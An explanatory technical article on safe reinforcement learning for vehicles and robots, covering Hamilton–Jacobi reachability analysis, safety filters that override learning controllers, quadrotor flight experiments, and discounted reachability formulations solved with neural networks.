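Each row of the table assumes less knowledge of the physics than the one before and offers a weaker guarantee. All the methods also need something safe to start from. Jeddi and colleagues see this as the main limitation of Chow's approach, because in many complex tasks nobody has a policy that already meets the constraints. Chow and colleagues suggest starting with the policy that minimises the safety cost, which is easy to compute when the transition probabilities are known. Otherwise, that policy must itself be learned,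 and nothing keeps the learner safe in the meantime.

The probabilities in the table also mean different things. Suppose a designer sets δ to 0.01 in the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues, and the crash-probability budget to 0.01 in the method of Chow and colleagues. If the assumptions hold, δ = 0.01 leaves a one-in-a-hundred chance that anything goes wrong during all of learning. The budget applies to each episode separately, so it allows ten crashes on average over a thousand episodes.

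The pendulums had nothing to hit, so they were safe as long as they returned to the target. When there is an obstacle, as with the autopilot and the hillside, a region of attraction is not enough to ensure safety, and any budget above zero still allows a collision. To rule out collisions, a designer has to start from the failure set and work out which states lead to it.

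## How does reachability analysis let an untrusted learner control a real vehicle?

Reachability analysis identifies the few states in which a learner's next action could make a crash unavoidable, so the learner can be overridden there and act freely elsewhere. The designer computes these states beforehand from a rough model of the vehicle and a limit on the model's error. The learner can be any program, even one that has not learned anything yet. Claire Tomlin's group, first at Stanford and later at Berkeley, developed this approach over more than a decade and tested it on quadrotors flying close to a laboratory floor.

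### The braking car as a game

Two equations describe the car that approaches a wall:

dp/dt = −v and dv/dt = u + d

Here p is the distance to the wall, v the speed, u the control (between −5 and 5 m/s²) and d the braking lost on a wet road (up to 1 m/s²). As with the two aircraft, u and d are the moves of two opposing players, and the safety value V is the smallest distance from the wall when both play perfectly.

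Fisac and colleagues compute V from a Hamilton–Jacobi equation in the form of a variational inequality, which combines two conditions and lets a different one bind in different parts of the state space:

min{ ℓ(x) − V(x,t), ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d [ ∂V/∂x · f(x,u,d) ] } = 0, with V(x,T) = ℓ(x)

In this equation, t is the present and T is when the game ends. Because time now runs continuously, f gives the rate at which the state changes, and ∂V/∂x · f is the rate at which V changes as the vehicle moves. The condition at time T holds because, with no time left, the smallest remaining margin is the current one. A solver starts from that condition and works backwards in time.

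The first term, ℓ − V, can't be negative, because the smallest margin from now on can't exceed the margin now. It is zero when the worst moment is now. The second term is the rate at which V changes under the best control and the worst disturbance. While the worst moment still lies ahead, this rate is zero, because V already assumes that control and disturbance. When the worst moment is now, V may rise, because the present margin stops counting once the vehicle moves on. So neither term is ever negative and at least one is always zero. As T moves further into the future, V stops depending on t inside the safe set, and ∂V/∂t drops out.

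For the car on a possibly wet road, V = p − v²/8. V grows by 1 for each extra metre of distance and shrinks by v/4 for each extra m/s of speed, so the second term is −v − (v/4)(u + d). Full braking, u = −5, makes this term as large as possible, and the worst disturbance, d = 1, makes it as small as possible. The term is then −v + (v/4)·4 = 0, as the equation requires. With this V, the stopping distance at 20 m/s is 50 m, compared with 40 m when d = 0.

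If the road is dry, V rises during full braking, and a car that starts braking at 50 m stops 10 m short of the wall. If ice reduces the braking deceleration by 2 m/s², V falls even under full braking, and the car would need almost 67 m to stop.

### Who moves first, and what the adversary may do

Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, proved that the solution of a closely related equation describes the backward reachable set exactly. The standard theory of such games counts only the state at the final moment, so a player could drive through the forbidden region, leave before time ran out, and still win. To prevent this, they let the adversary freeze the motion at any time. Once the first player enters the forbidden region, the adversary can hold it there until the end. They also report that a formulation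 from the group's earlier papers worked in computations but was unsound for some problems.

Mitchell and colleagues let the adversary respond to the control's current move because any resulting error can only make the unsafe set too large. But the adversary may change d abruptly at every instant, which is too pessimistic if d represents something constant, such as a vehicle's unknown mass.

They tested their program on a pursuit between two identical vehicles, a problem whose exact solution is known. At about 240,000 points on the edge of the reachable set, the average error was less than 3 per cent of a grid cell and the largest was about one cell. The error can be in either direction, so a computed unsafe set may be slightly too small even though the theory is exact.

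They also summarise a trial with records of real air traffic, in which a program raised an alert whenever one aircraft of a pair entered the other's reachable set. In about 1,600 cases from the centre that controls traffic over northern California and Nevada, the program caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. The program used reachable sets only to give warnings, but protecting a vehicle from its own controller requires using them to determine when to take over.

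### The least-restrictive filter

Fisac and colleagues use a rule with two cases:

- If V(x) > 0, carry out whatever action the learner chooses.
- Otherwise, carry out the safe action u*(x), the control that maximises min_d [ ∂V/∂x · f(x,u,d) ].

A vehicle moves continuously, so V can't go from positive to negative without passing through zero. At zero, the safe action keeps V from falling under any allowed disturbance. The learner can therefore take any action while V is positive, and its algorithm can change its policy at any time. Control theorists call such a rule least restrictive. The learner in the car can even accelerate towards the wall, as long as the distance exceeds v²/8.

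The rule assumes that the filter monitors V continuously, but a computer checks it at intervals. If it checks ten times a second and the learner accelerates fully while the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s on a wet road, V can fall by about 5 m between checks. A real filter must therefore step in slightly before V reaches zero.

When V reaches zero, the filter could choose the action closest to the learner's choice among those that keep V from falling. Fisac and colleagues prefer the full safe action because it raises V fastest, which leaves a safety margin in case the model is wrong.

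They judge safety methods by three criteria. A method should keep the system safe with high probability, given what the designer knows (high confidence). It should work with any learning algorithm without changes to that algorithm (modularity). It should interfere only when safety strictly requires it, then hand control back as soon as possible (minimal intervention).

Earlier demonstrations of learning on real vehicles had instead relied on a trained pilot ready to take over an autonomous helicopter, an empty test track for a car learning power slides, and a net around a quadrotor practising flips. Fisac and colleagues object that handovers to pilots often cause accidents and that such precautions don't carry over to other settings. They also write that Perkins and Barto's Lyapunov method gives solid guarantees but substantially restricts the learner, and that Berkenkamp and colleagues'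 Lyapunov method certifies a region of attraction without considering forbidden states.

The filter meets the second and third criteria by construction. Whether it meets the first depends on the bound on d.

### Learning how wrong the model is

The combination of a learner and a reachability-based override goes back to Jeremy Gillula, a student of Tomlin's. His Stanford thesis, *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis*, describes a test in which a real quadrotor had to keep a ground vehicle in its field of view. The controller was given only a limit on what the vehicle could do and had to build a model of the vehicle's movements during the flight.

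Gillula and Tomlin (2012), in *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, estimated the worst-case disturbance from flight data. While flying, their quadrotor safely learned an altitude controller that performed better than the one they had tuned by hand. They believed this was the first work in robotics to learn worst-case disturbances online to guarantee safety.

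In 2014 Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues pointed out in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* that this method had no principled way of dealing with measurement noise, outliers or states the vehicle had not yet visited. It also started from a cautious safe set and assumed that every later estimate would still be too small, which is often false in practice.

Their remedy, which Fisac and colleagues later developed further, was a Gaussian process, the kind of statistical model that Berkenkamp and colleagues used for the dynamics. Here it models only the error. At each moment of a flight, the difference between the measured acceleration and the one the simple model predicts is a noisy measurement of d at the current state. From these measurements the Gaussian process estimates, for every state, a mean d̄(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The allowed disturbances are then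 those between

d̄(x) − zσ(x) and d̄(x) + zσ(x)

where z sets the level of confidence. Fisac and colleagues use 95 per cent, so z is about 1.96. The program solves the Hamilton–Jacobi equation again with the new intervals, which gives a new V, a new safe set and a new safe action.

Like Berkenkamp and colleagues' fixed β of 2, the 95 per cent applies to each state alone, not to all states at once.

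### Checking the bound in flight

Solving the equation again takes seconds or minutes, and in the meantime the vehicle relies on a safe set that new measurements may already contradict. Akametalu and colleagues wanted to detect such conflicts before they caused a crash. They believed nobody working on reachability had done so before.

Their approach relies on the fact that the bound doesn't have to be correct everywhere. Suppose the last 10 m in front of the wall are icy, and the bound of 1 m/s² holds on the rest of the road. Braking when V reaches 0 can fail, because the car may still be moving at almost 9 m/s when it gets to the ice. Braking when V reaches 10 works, because wherever V equals 10 the car is at least 10 m from the wall, on road where the bound holds. Full braking therefore keeps V at 10 or above, and the car never touches the ice. In general, if the bound is correct at every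 state where V equals some number α ≥ 0, the safe action keeps the vehicle among the states where V is at least α, however wrong the model is elsewhere.

The theorem doesn't identify a suitable α, so Akametalu and colleagues use measurements to choose it. They compare each measured disturbance with the allowed interval and calculate a reliability margin, which is 1 in the middle of the interval, 0 at its edge and negative outside. When the margin falls to a threshold (0.1 in their flights), the filter takes the current value of V as the new minimum, then applies the safe action whenever V is at or below it. Until the next model is ready, the permitted region can shrink but not grow.

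To test the check, they gave a quadrotor a disturbance bound a tenth of the one they had used before, so that the model was wrong everywhere. With the ordinary filter, the quadrotor hit the ground twice in a row. With the check, the filter immediately began shrinking the permitted region and continued until the quadrotor reached the safest state according to the model, where it stayed until a better model was ready. The measured disturbance had been outside the interval from the start, so the theorem did not apply, and the quadrotor's survival is evidence from only one flight.

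Fisac and colleagues replaced the margin with a probability. Their local confidence λ(x) is the probability, given all measurements so far, that the true disturbance at the current state lies within the interval the filter is using. The learner keeps control only while V(x) > 0 and λ(x) exceeds a threshold λ₀. Suppose the filter computes an interval of ±0.98 m/s² at some state from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which makes λ 0.95. If new measurements then move the mean to 0.6, λ drops to 0.78, and if they move it to 1.0, λ drops to 0.48. With λ₀ at 0.7, the filter would leave the learner in control after the first change and override it after the second. If λ later recovers, the learner regains control, so the permitted region can grow again without a new model.

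Setting λ₀ close to 0.95 leads to overrides after minor deviations, while setting it low makes it more likely that the disturbance leaves the interval before the filter reacts.

This check uses only the current state. The theorem about contours would justify a stronger check, based on the probability that the interval is correct along at least one whole contour between 0 and the current V. If the filter takes over when that probability falls to a threshold, the probability of staying safe forever is at least that threshold. Fisac and colleagues developed this global check but found it too slow to use in flight, because the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 sample points at a time. In flight they used the local check, which guarantees only that, with probability at least λ(x), the safe action does not lower V at that moment. They call it a useful heuristic for keeping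 the vehicle out of unexplored and possibly unsafe regions.

### Three quadrotor experiments

All three experiments use a model with two state variables, altitude x₁ and vertical speed x₂:

dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = k·u + k₀ − 9.8 + d(x)

The control u, between 0 and 1, is the thrust command. Fisac and colleagues found the constants k and k₀ by putting the quadrotor on a scale and measuring how much the reading dropped at different thrusts. The failure set is the floor at 0 m and the ceiling at 2.8 m. The learner uses a policy gradient method, which adjusts the weights of a simple thrust formula in the direction that reduces the tracking error.

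In the first experiment, the learner's task is to alternate between hovering at 1.5 m and at 0.1 m. All the weights start at zero, so its first action is to switch off the thrust in mid-air. The assumed model error is ±1.5 m/s² everywhere, and the online check is off.

A falling quadrotor is like the braking car, with the floor as the wall and the rotors as brakes. Suppose full thrust could slow its fall by 5 m/s², but model error might reduce this by 1.5 m/s². If the quadrotor started falling from rest at 1.5 m, the filter would have to step in after about 0.4 m, at 2.8 m/s. In the real flight, the filter commanded full thrust when the quadrotor reached the edge of the safe set, and it came to a hover just above the floor. For several seconds, control switched rapidly between the filter and the learner. The real error was presumably milder than the worst case, so V rose as soon as the filter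 braked, and the learner got control back and let the quadrotor drop again. After about 40 seconds, the learner managed to climb towards its target. The quadrotor never crashed, and by 60 seconds it roughly followed the target, with the filter stepping in only during steep descents.

In the second experiment, Fisac and colleagues ran the whole system, including the safe-set updates and the confidence check. The learner started with hand-tuned weights, and the first safe set was again based on a disturbance bound of ±1.5 m/s². After 10 seconds of flight, the program computed a new disturbance interval from the data. The new safe set came into use about 2 seconds later, and it was too large. Measured disturbances soon came close to the edge of the interval, confidence fell, and the filter overrode the learner several times, which kept the quadrotor away from the floor even though its target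 was there. A third safe set, computed from 20 seconds of data, was between the first two in size, and after that low confidence caused no more overrides. The quadrotor had by then left the first safe set, but it stayed inside the last set computed for the whole flight, including the time before that set was computed.

The third experiment uses a lighter quadrotor, which wind affects more, and an assumed error of ±2 m/s². The quadrotor follows a slow wave up and down. At about 45 seconds, someone switches on a fan on the ground that blows at the quadrotor from the side and slightly upwards, so its effect grows as the quadrotor descends. The quadrotor now needs some of its thrust to stay level and in place, which affects its vertical motion like an unknown force.

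| Experiment | Assumed error at the start | Online check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at zero, free fall | ±1.5 m/s² | off | No crash; rough tracking after about 60 s |
| Safe set updated in flight | ±1.5 m/s² | on | Overrides near the floor until the third safe set was ready |
| Fan at about 45 s | ±2 m/s² | off | Repeated collisions with the ground |
| Fan at about 45 s | ±2 m/s² | on | No collision; the quadrotor avoided the windy region |

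The two fan flights are the clearest evidence for the check because they differ only in whether it was used. Without it, the filter still applied its safe action, but it calculated the action and its timing from a model that was no longer accurate.

### What the flights do not establish

A separate onboard controller kept the quadrotor level and in place, so the safety analysis covered only vertical motion. Cameras around the room measured its position precisely, whereas a vehicle outdoors would have to estimate its position. The guarantee does not cover a loss of sideways control or an error in the measured position.

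The theory also doesn't cover the fan, because it treats the disturbance as a fixed function of the state, and switching on a fan mid-flight changes that function. Fisac and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian process could take time as an input, so that older measurements count for less, but they did not do this in the experiment. The check worked because the wind grew gradually stronger towards the floor and the quadrotor flew through weak wind before it met strong wind.

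A more abrupt hazard might have given no warning in time. Fisac and colleagues prove that if the true disturbance is inside the interval now, it stays inside for at least

Δt = m / ((L_d + L_D)·C)

where m is its distance from the edge of the interval, L_d and L_D limit how quickly the disturbance and the interval can change from one state to the next, and C limits how quickly the state changes. If the disturbance can change sharply over a short distance, as at the edge of an ice patch, L_d is large and Δt may be too short for braking.

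The first experiment also exposed a conflict between the filter and the learner. The policy gradient method is on-policy, which means that it learns from the results of its own actions. While the filter is in control, the observations carry no information about how the learner's commands would have worked, so frequent overrides slow learning down. Akametalu and colleagues had already tried to reduce the number of overrides by including the safety value in the learner's cost:

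cost with safety = ordinary cost − γ·log(V(x) − V_L)

V_L is the current minimum for V, and γ is a small weight. The added cost is almost constant deep inside the permitted region and grows without limit towards its edge, so it penalises the learner for nearing the boundary before the filter has to step in. In a simulated test, a cart had to swing up a pole without leaving a one-metre track. With the added term, the learner mastered the task sooner and the filter intervened less. The method is less modular, however, because the learning algorithm now has to change.

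Another solution is a learner that can use data from actions it did not choose. Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) used one in a simulation of the same vertical task in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*. It learned to track the target decently in about 15 minutes, and the filter kept the vehicle within the safe set throughout.

### The cost of the grid

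The program could compute a new safe set in two seconds because the quadrotor's vertical motion has only two state variables. The usual solvers store V at every point of a grid, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does in Berkenkamp and colleagues' checks. Control theorists call this the curse of dimensionality. The table assumes 100 points per variable and eight bytes per value of V.

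| State variables | Grid points | Memory for one copy of V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 80 kilobytes |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 8 megabytes |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 800 megabytes |
| 6 | 10¹² | 8 terabytes |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 800 million terabytes |

Mitchell and colleagues reported in 2005 that their program handled up to three variables interactively, and four or five slowly on a computer with enough memory. Faster computers raise this limit only slightly, because each additional variable multiplies the work by 100. Herbert and colleagues consider a quadrotor with ten state variables. Even a coarser grid, with 50 points per variable, would have about 10¹⁷ points. At their estimate of a thousandth of a second per point, the computation would take about three million years.

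Splitting the problem made the reachability computation feasible for a quadrotor. If the quadrotor stays close to level, its forward-backward, side-to-side and vertical motions don't affect one another. The first two have four state variables each (position, speed, tilt and rate of tilt), and the third has two. Three small grids can then replace the large one, and the resulting safe set is still exact for this model. The model becomes inaccurate if the quadrotor tilts steeply.

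With splitting alone, updating the safe set took 3.1 hours. Herbert and colleagues cut this to 22 minutes by starting each computation from the previous V instead of the margin ℓ, and then to 2 minutes by first solving the problem on a coarse grid. Starting from an earlier V provably gives either the exact safe set or a conservative one.

In a full simulation with wind in one corner of a room, updating the safe set took 3.3 minutes on average. Until an update was ready, the filter kept the quadrotor in a smaller part of the old safe set. The simulated quadrotor followed a figure of eight under a conventional controller, so the simulation tested updates to a safe set with ten variables but did not test a learner inside one. Herbert and colleagues had not yet flown their method on a real vehicle.

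The two-variable version of their simulation repeated the fan experiment and added the step that Fisac and colleagues had left out, computing a new safe set after the wind started. At first the filter kept the quadrotor high, as in the real flight. The program then learned that the wind was pushing the quadrotor upwards, away from the floor, so the filter let it descend again. The check alone could detect that the model was wrong, but distinguishing a helpful wind from a dangerous one required a new model.

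Bansal and colleagues review other ways to avoid computing V on a full grid. A designer can treat some state variables as disturbances, which makes the problem smaller but the safe set more conservative. For linear systems, a formula gives V at a single state without computing it at others. FaSTrack plans a path with a simple model and uses a reachability game to compute how far the real vehicle can stray from it. The planner then keeps at least that distance from every obstacle. All of these methods need a system with a convenient structure. For vehicles without one, researchers had begun by 2017 to approximate V with neural networks, mostly on problems with two or three variables, where the result could still be checked on a grid.

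## How was reachability rewritten so that reinforcement learning could solve it?

The solvers that protected the quadrotors store V on a grid. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit of such solvers at about five state variables. Reinforcement learning handles larger systems because it trains a neural network on sampled transitions and needs neither a grid nor a formula for the dynamics. But its standard algorithms estimate sums of rewards, and V is a minimum. In 2018 and 2019 Tomlin's group changed the equation for V so that these algorithms could solve it. The control theorists borrowed the discount factor from reinforcement learning, along with the convergence proof that depends on it.

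### A recursion with too many solutions

In discrete time and without a disturbance, the safety value obeys

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max_u V(x′) }

where x′ is the next state. The smallest margin from now on is either the present margin or the smallest one still to come, whichever is lower. A solver can start from a guess for V, compute the right-hand side at every state, take the results as its new guess, and repeat. Temporal-difference learning does the same with samples. After each observed step from x to x′, it computes the right-hand side as a target and moves its estimate of V(x) part of the way there.

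Both procedures find the right answer from any starting guess for discounted sums, but they may not for the minimum. For example, a broken-down car that stands 5 m from a wall and will never move again has V = 5. Its next state is the same as its present one, so the recursion requires only that V = min{5, V}, which 5, 0 and −7 all satisfy. A learner that starts at −7 therefore never changes its estimate. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) show more generally, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, that any constant lower than every margin satisfies the recursion at every state. A learner stuck on such a constant would classify the whole state space as unsafe.

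The update corrects guesses that are too high, since min{5, 9} is 5. Grid solvers therefore start from V = ℓ, which is never too low. This is also why Herbert and colleagues could safely restart from an old V. A neural network's initial estimates are arbitrary, and updating it at one state also changes its estimates at others, so nobody can ensure that they stay above the true V.

The recursion for sums avoids this problem because it is a contraction. Applying it to two different guesses multiplies the largest gap between them by at most the discount factor γ, which is below 1, so all guesses converge to a single solution as the recursion is repeated. Akametalu and colleagues therefore looked for a way to discount a minimum.

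### A chance of stopping at every step

Simply multiplying the margin k steps ahead by γ^k fails. The broken-down car keeps a margin of 5 m forever, but its discounted margins 5γ, 5γ², ... fall towards zero, so their minimum makes a safe car look as if it were on the edge. Akametalu and colleagues avoided this by first subtracting from every margin a number L that is at least as large as any margin. Each shifted margin ℓ − L is then zero or negative, so discounting moves it up towards zero and distant events count for less, as they should. They tested the method on two standard problems, a point mass with position and speed, and a pursuit game with three state variables.

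A year later, Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, used a different formula, which most later work has adopted:

V(x) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(x) + γ·min{ ℓ(x), max_u V(x′) }

One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. With probability 1 − γ the episode ends now, and the score is the current margin. Otherwise the score is the smaller of the current margin and the score from the next step on. V is then the smallest margin met before the episode ends, averaged over the random ending time, under the policy that maximizes this average.

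The contraction proof starts with two guesses for V that differ by at most 10 at any state. Choosing the best action for each guess cannot increase this maximum difference, and neither can taking the smaller of each result and the same ℓ(x). Multiplying by γ = 0.9 then reduces the difference to at most 9. The next round reduces it to at most 8.1, and further rounds shrink it toward zero. For the broken-down car, the equation becomes V = 0.5 + 0.9·min{5, V}, whose only solution is 5. A learner that starts at −7 moves to −5.8, then to about −4.7, and converges to 5.

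Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in their survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, add that the 2019 formula has a tighter contraction than the 2018 one, so learning can converge faster.

For each state x and action u, the learner usually stores Q(x, u), the value of taking u now and acting as safely as possible afterwards. This also simplifies the safety filter, which needed a model to find the safe action in the quadrotor flights. With Q, the filter can look up the value of the learner's proposed action and, if that value is too low, carry out the action with the highest Q instead.

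The learner gives up safety during training. Fisac's earlier filter relied on a V computed before the first flight, whereas a learner without a model locates the failure set by entering it. Most of this work therefore trains in simulation.

### How the discount moves the boundary

Consider a chain of three states in which the controller has no choice. The first leads to the second, the second to the third, and the system then stays in the third. Their margins are 3, 1 and −1, so the system always fails, and the true V is −1 at every state. With γ = 0.9 the formula gives:

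- third state: 0.1·(−1) + 0.9·(−1) = −1
- second state: 0.1·1 + 0.9·(−1) = −0.8
- first state: 0.1·3 + 0.9·(−0.8) = −0.42

All three are negative, as they should be. With γ = 0.5, the third state still gets −1, but the second gets 0 and the first gets 0.5·3 + 0.5·0 = +1.5. A filter would treat the first state as comfortably safe, although failure is unavoidable two steps later. In this chain, the first state gets a negative value only if γ is above about 0.82. The 2018 formula with L = 3 gives the first state less accurate values, −0.24 at γ = 0.9 and +2 at γ = 0.5.

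These errors always make a state look safer than it is, because ending an episode early can only remove moments from it, possibly including the worst one. The discounted value is therefore never below the true V, and it converges to V as γ approaches 1.

The car approaching a wall at 20 m/s, which needs 40 m to stop, shows how close to 1 γ has to be. Suppose the controller acts ten times a second and ℓ is the distance to the wall, negative beyond it.

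| γ | Rounds needed to cut the error a thousandfold | Distance below which the car counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 | 14 m |
| 0.99 | about 690 | 35 m |
| 0.999 | about 6,900 | 39.5 m |

At γ = 0.99, a common setting for reward problems, a filter would begin braking at 35 m, and the car would hit the wall at 7 m/s. Setting γ closer to 1 corrects the boundary but slows learning in proportion. A common compromise is to start with a low γ and raise it during training, so that each stage begins from a nearly correct V.

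Several recent papers object to this distortion. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Fisac's operator with scaling to higher dimensions but criticises its discounting as ad hoc. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a contraction operator that leaves the boundary of the reachable set unchanged. In its numerical experiments, the boundary matched that of a conventional Hamilton–Jacobi solution.

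A simple way to keep the boundary in place is to measure only harm. Let h(x) be zero outside the failure set and positive inside it, and let the value be the largest h the system will meet. Discounting can then shrink a positive value but cannot change its sign. In the three-state chain, with h equal to 0, 0 and 1, even γ = 0.5 gives values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so every state that leads to failure still has a positive value. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same property for arrival at a safe base. There a state's value depends on β^k, where β is the discount and k is the number of steps to the first safe arrival, and discounting does not change which states have a positive value.

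This has drawbacks too. If a crash is 200 steps away and γ is 0.9, the value is below one in a billion, too small for any neural network to distinguish from zero. The value is also exactly zero throughout the safe set, so a filter can't use it to detect that the car is nearing the edge.

### From small systems to a running robot

Fisac and colleagues first compared Q-learning results with analytic and numerical solutions, which exist only for small systems, to confirm the formula. They then learned safe sets and safety policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. The largest was the half-cheetah, a flat two-legged running figure that is a standard test in reinforcement learning. For the half-cheetah and the lunar lander, a small spacecraft that has to land gently, they combined the safety value with REINFORCE, a policy gradient method from the 1990s.

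The half-cheetah has eighteen state variables, far too many for a grid, so its learned safe set could not be checked against an exact solution. The learned policy's success shows that it works from the states where it was tested, but not that the boundary of the safe set is correct.

### Reaching a goal without failing first

Safety alone does not complete a task, so Hsu and colleagues extended the method to reach-avoid problems, in which the system has to reach a target set without entering the failure set on the way. These problems cannot be solved by treating safety and reaching the target separately. A car may be able to stop in front of a wall, and may be able to reach a garage behind the wall by driving through it, but be unable to reach the garage without hitting the wall. Conversely, an aircraft that cannot refuel is outside the safe set because it will eventually come down, yet it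 may still be able to reach the runway first.

Let g(x) be a goal margin that is non-negative inside the target set and negative outside it. With the signs arranged so that positive values are good, the discounted equation of Hsu and colleagues is

V(x) = (1 − γ)·min{ℓ(x), g(x)} + γ·min{ ℓ(x), max{ g(x), max_u V(x′) } }

The inner step takes the higher of two scores, one for being at the goal now and one for reaching it later. The outer step caps the result at the present safety margin. If the episode ends now, the score is positive only if the system is already at the goal.

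For that reason, discounting can now only make the result too cautious. In another forced chain, the safety margins are 3, 1 and 2 and the goal margins are −2, −1 and 1, so the system reaches the goal safely in two steps. With γ = 0.9 the values are 0.52, 0.8 and 1, which have the correct sign. With γ = 0.5 they are −1, 0 and 1, and the first state is wrongly classed as one from which the system cannot reach the goal safely. Stopping early can turn a success into a failure but never the reverse. Hsu and colleagues prove that the computed set lies inside the true one for any γ and approaches it as γ goes to 1. The proof applies to the exact solution of the equation, which a neural network only approximates.

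They trained the networks with double deep Q-learning, in which one network picks the next action and a second one scores it. They compared the results with exact solutions where available. They also tested two larger systems with six state variables each, the lunar lander and a game between an attacking and a defending car. For these, they ran the learned policy from many starting states and checked whether it succeeded where V predicted it would.

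Hsu and colleagues treat the learned policy as an "untrusted oracle." At run time, a supervisor simulates what the policy would do next and allows an action only if the simulated path ends safely.

A reach-avoid value also does not depend on what happens after the system reaches the goal, so a state can count as a success even if the system crashes a moment later. To keep the system safe afterwards, a designer can first solve the pure safety problem, then replace the goal margin g with the smaller of g and the resulting safety value.

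### Training against an opponent

The 2019 formula does not include disturbances. Adding random ones to the training simulator is not enough, because the learner then prepares for typical disturbances. Suppose the road reduces the car's braking by a random amount between 0 and 1 m/s², redrawn ten times a second. The reductions average about 0.5 m/s², so the car stops from 20 m/s in about 44 m, and a learner would learn that 46 m is nearly always enough. On a road that is wet all the way, the reduction stays at 1 m/s² and the car needs 50 m. If it starts braking 46 m from a wall, it hits the wall at almost 6 m/s.

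The game from the previous section solves this because it assumes the worst disturbance at every step. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the discounted form, which replaces max_u V(x′) with max_u min_d V(x′). The worst d is hard to find when it is impossible to try them all.

Kai-Chieh Hsu, Duy Nguyen and Jaime Fisac did this in 2023 by training a second policy as the opponent. Their method, Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety, is abbreviated ISAACS, which is also the surname of the founder of differential games. A control network learns to raise V while a disturbance network learns to lower it within limits the designer sets, so each has to adapt as the other improves. A third network, the critic, estimates V from their interactions.

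The opponent is also only a trained network. If it fails to find the worst disturbance, V comes out too high, and nothing in the training reveals this. So Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, like the reach-avoid work, use the learned safety policy only as a fallback inside a filter. Before allowing an action, the filter computes a set containing every path that the allowed disturbances could produce under the fallback policy, and checks that the whole set avoids failure. They tested ISAACS on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to compare the learned policy with a numerically computed optimum.

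### Solving the equation without a learner's experience

Neural networks can also solve the Hamilton–Jacobi equation directly. DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin published in 2021, represents V as a network whose inputs are the state and time. Its training needs no examples of correct values because the error is how far a candidate is from satisfying the equation.

For the car on a dry road, the true value is p − v²/10. Suppose the network currently outputs p − v²/12, as if the brakes were stronger. At 60 m from the wall and 20 m/s, the car's motion toward the wall lowers this value by 20 per second, while full braking raises it by only 16.7. With the correct V the two rates would cancel, so training adjusts the network to remove the discrepancy of 3.3 per second.

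Liu, Cho and Choi (2026), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty*, write out the quantity that the training minimises. It adds up two errors over randomly drawn states and times:

- the difference between V and ℓ when no time is left
- the amount by which the left side of the Hamilton–Jacobi equation from the previous section, here without a disturbance, differs from zero

The network uses sine activation functions instead of the more common piecewise-linear ones because the error depends on the slopes of V as well as its values, and the slopes of a piecewise-linear network change abruptly.

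DeepReach needs a formula for the dynamics from which the best control is easy to find, whereas Fisac's recursion needs only transitions from a simulator. But DeepReach checks states drawn from the whole space, including those that a learning policy would rarely visit. Bansal and Tomlin demonstrated DeepReach on collision avoidance among several vehicles, with nine state variables, and on two cars in a narrow passage, with ten.

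Liu and colleagues do not need a fully known model. They assume that physics supplies the form of the equations and that only some constants, such as thrust per unit of mass, are unknown. They use measurements to get a probability distribution for the constants, then solve for V using a pessimistic estimate of how fast the best control can raise it. With probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate does not exceed the true rate at any state. The Gaussian process in the quadrotor flights gave a probabilistic guarantee only for each state separately. In Liu's model, a few constants determine the dynamics everywhere, so data from one place also reduce the uncertainty in others.

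They tried this with δ = 0.1 on a lunar lander with six state variables, using five short trajectories of 20 measurements each. In simulated trials, the safe set was conservative. On a system with two variables, a version that treated the best estimate of the constants as exact classified some unsafe states as safe.

### Reward under a reachability constraint

A safety value can also replace the budget in a constrained Markov decision process. Ganai and colleagues object that a positive budget, like the one Chow and colleagues used, always permits some violations, and that the designer has to tune it for each environment.

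Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning, which Dongjie Yu and colleagues published in 2022, has no budget. As Ganai and colleagues describe it, if some policy can avoid all violations from a given state, the learner maximises reward subject to never violating a constraint. Otherwise, it minimises the worst future violation. The constraint uses the recursion of Fisac and colleagues, evaluated for the learner's current policy. A network gives each state its own Lagrange multiplier, because a single multiplier for the whole task could let caution at one state offset a violation at another.

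The learner doesn't know at the start which states belong to which kind, so it has to learn this together with the policy. If it misclassifies a state, it pursues the wrong goal there. Yu and colleagues prove convergence with the theory of stochastic approximation, which Chow had used earlier for constrained problems. The proof covers only the policy at the end of training, so it doesn't guarantee safety during training. They applied the method to problems with 112 state variables, most of them lidar measurements of the distance to surrounding objects.

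An earlier method by Bingqing Chen and colleagues (2021) trains two policies, one for reward and one for safety, and switches to the safety policy when the state is unsafe according to the learned value. They used it to drive a simulated race car from camera images. A network first compressed the images and the car's speed into 40 numbers.

When transitions are random, the smallest future margin is less useful, because almost every state carries some risk of a violation. In 2023, Ganai and colleagues therefore replaced it with the probability of ever violating a constraint. This probability obeys a similar recursion, in which a state inside the failure set has the value 1 and any other state has the average value of its successors. If each of the next ten steps carries a 1 per cent risk, the probability of a violation during those steps is 9.6 per cent. The group's experiments had up to 76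 state variables, again mostly lidar readings.

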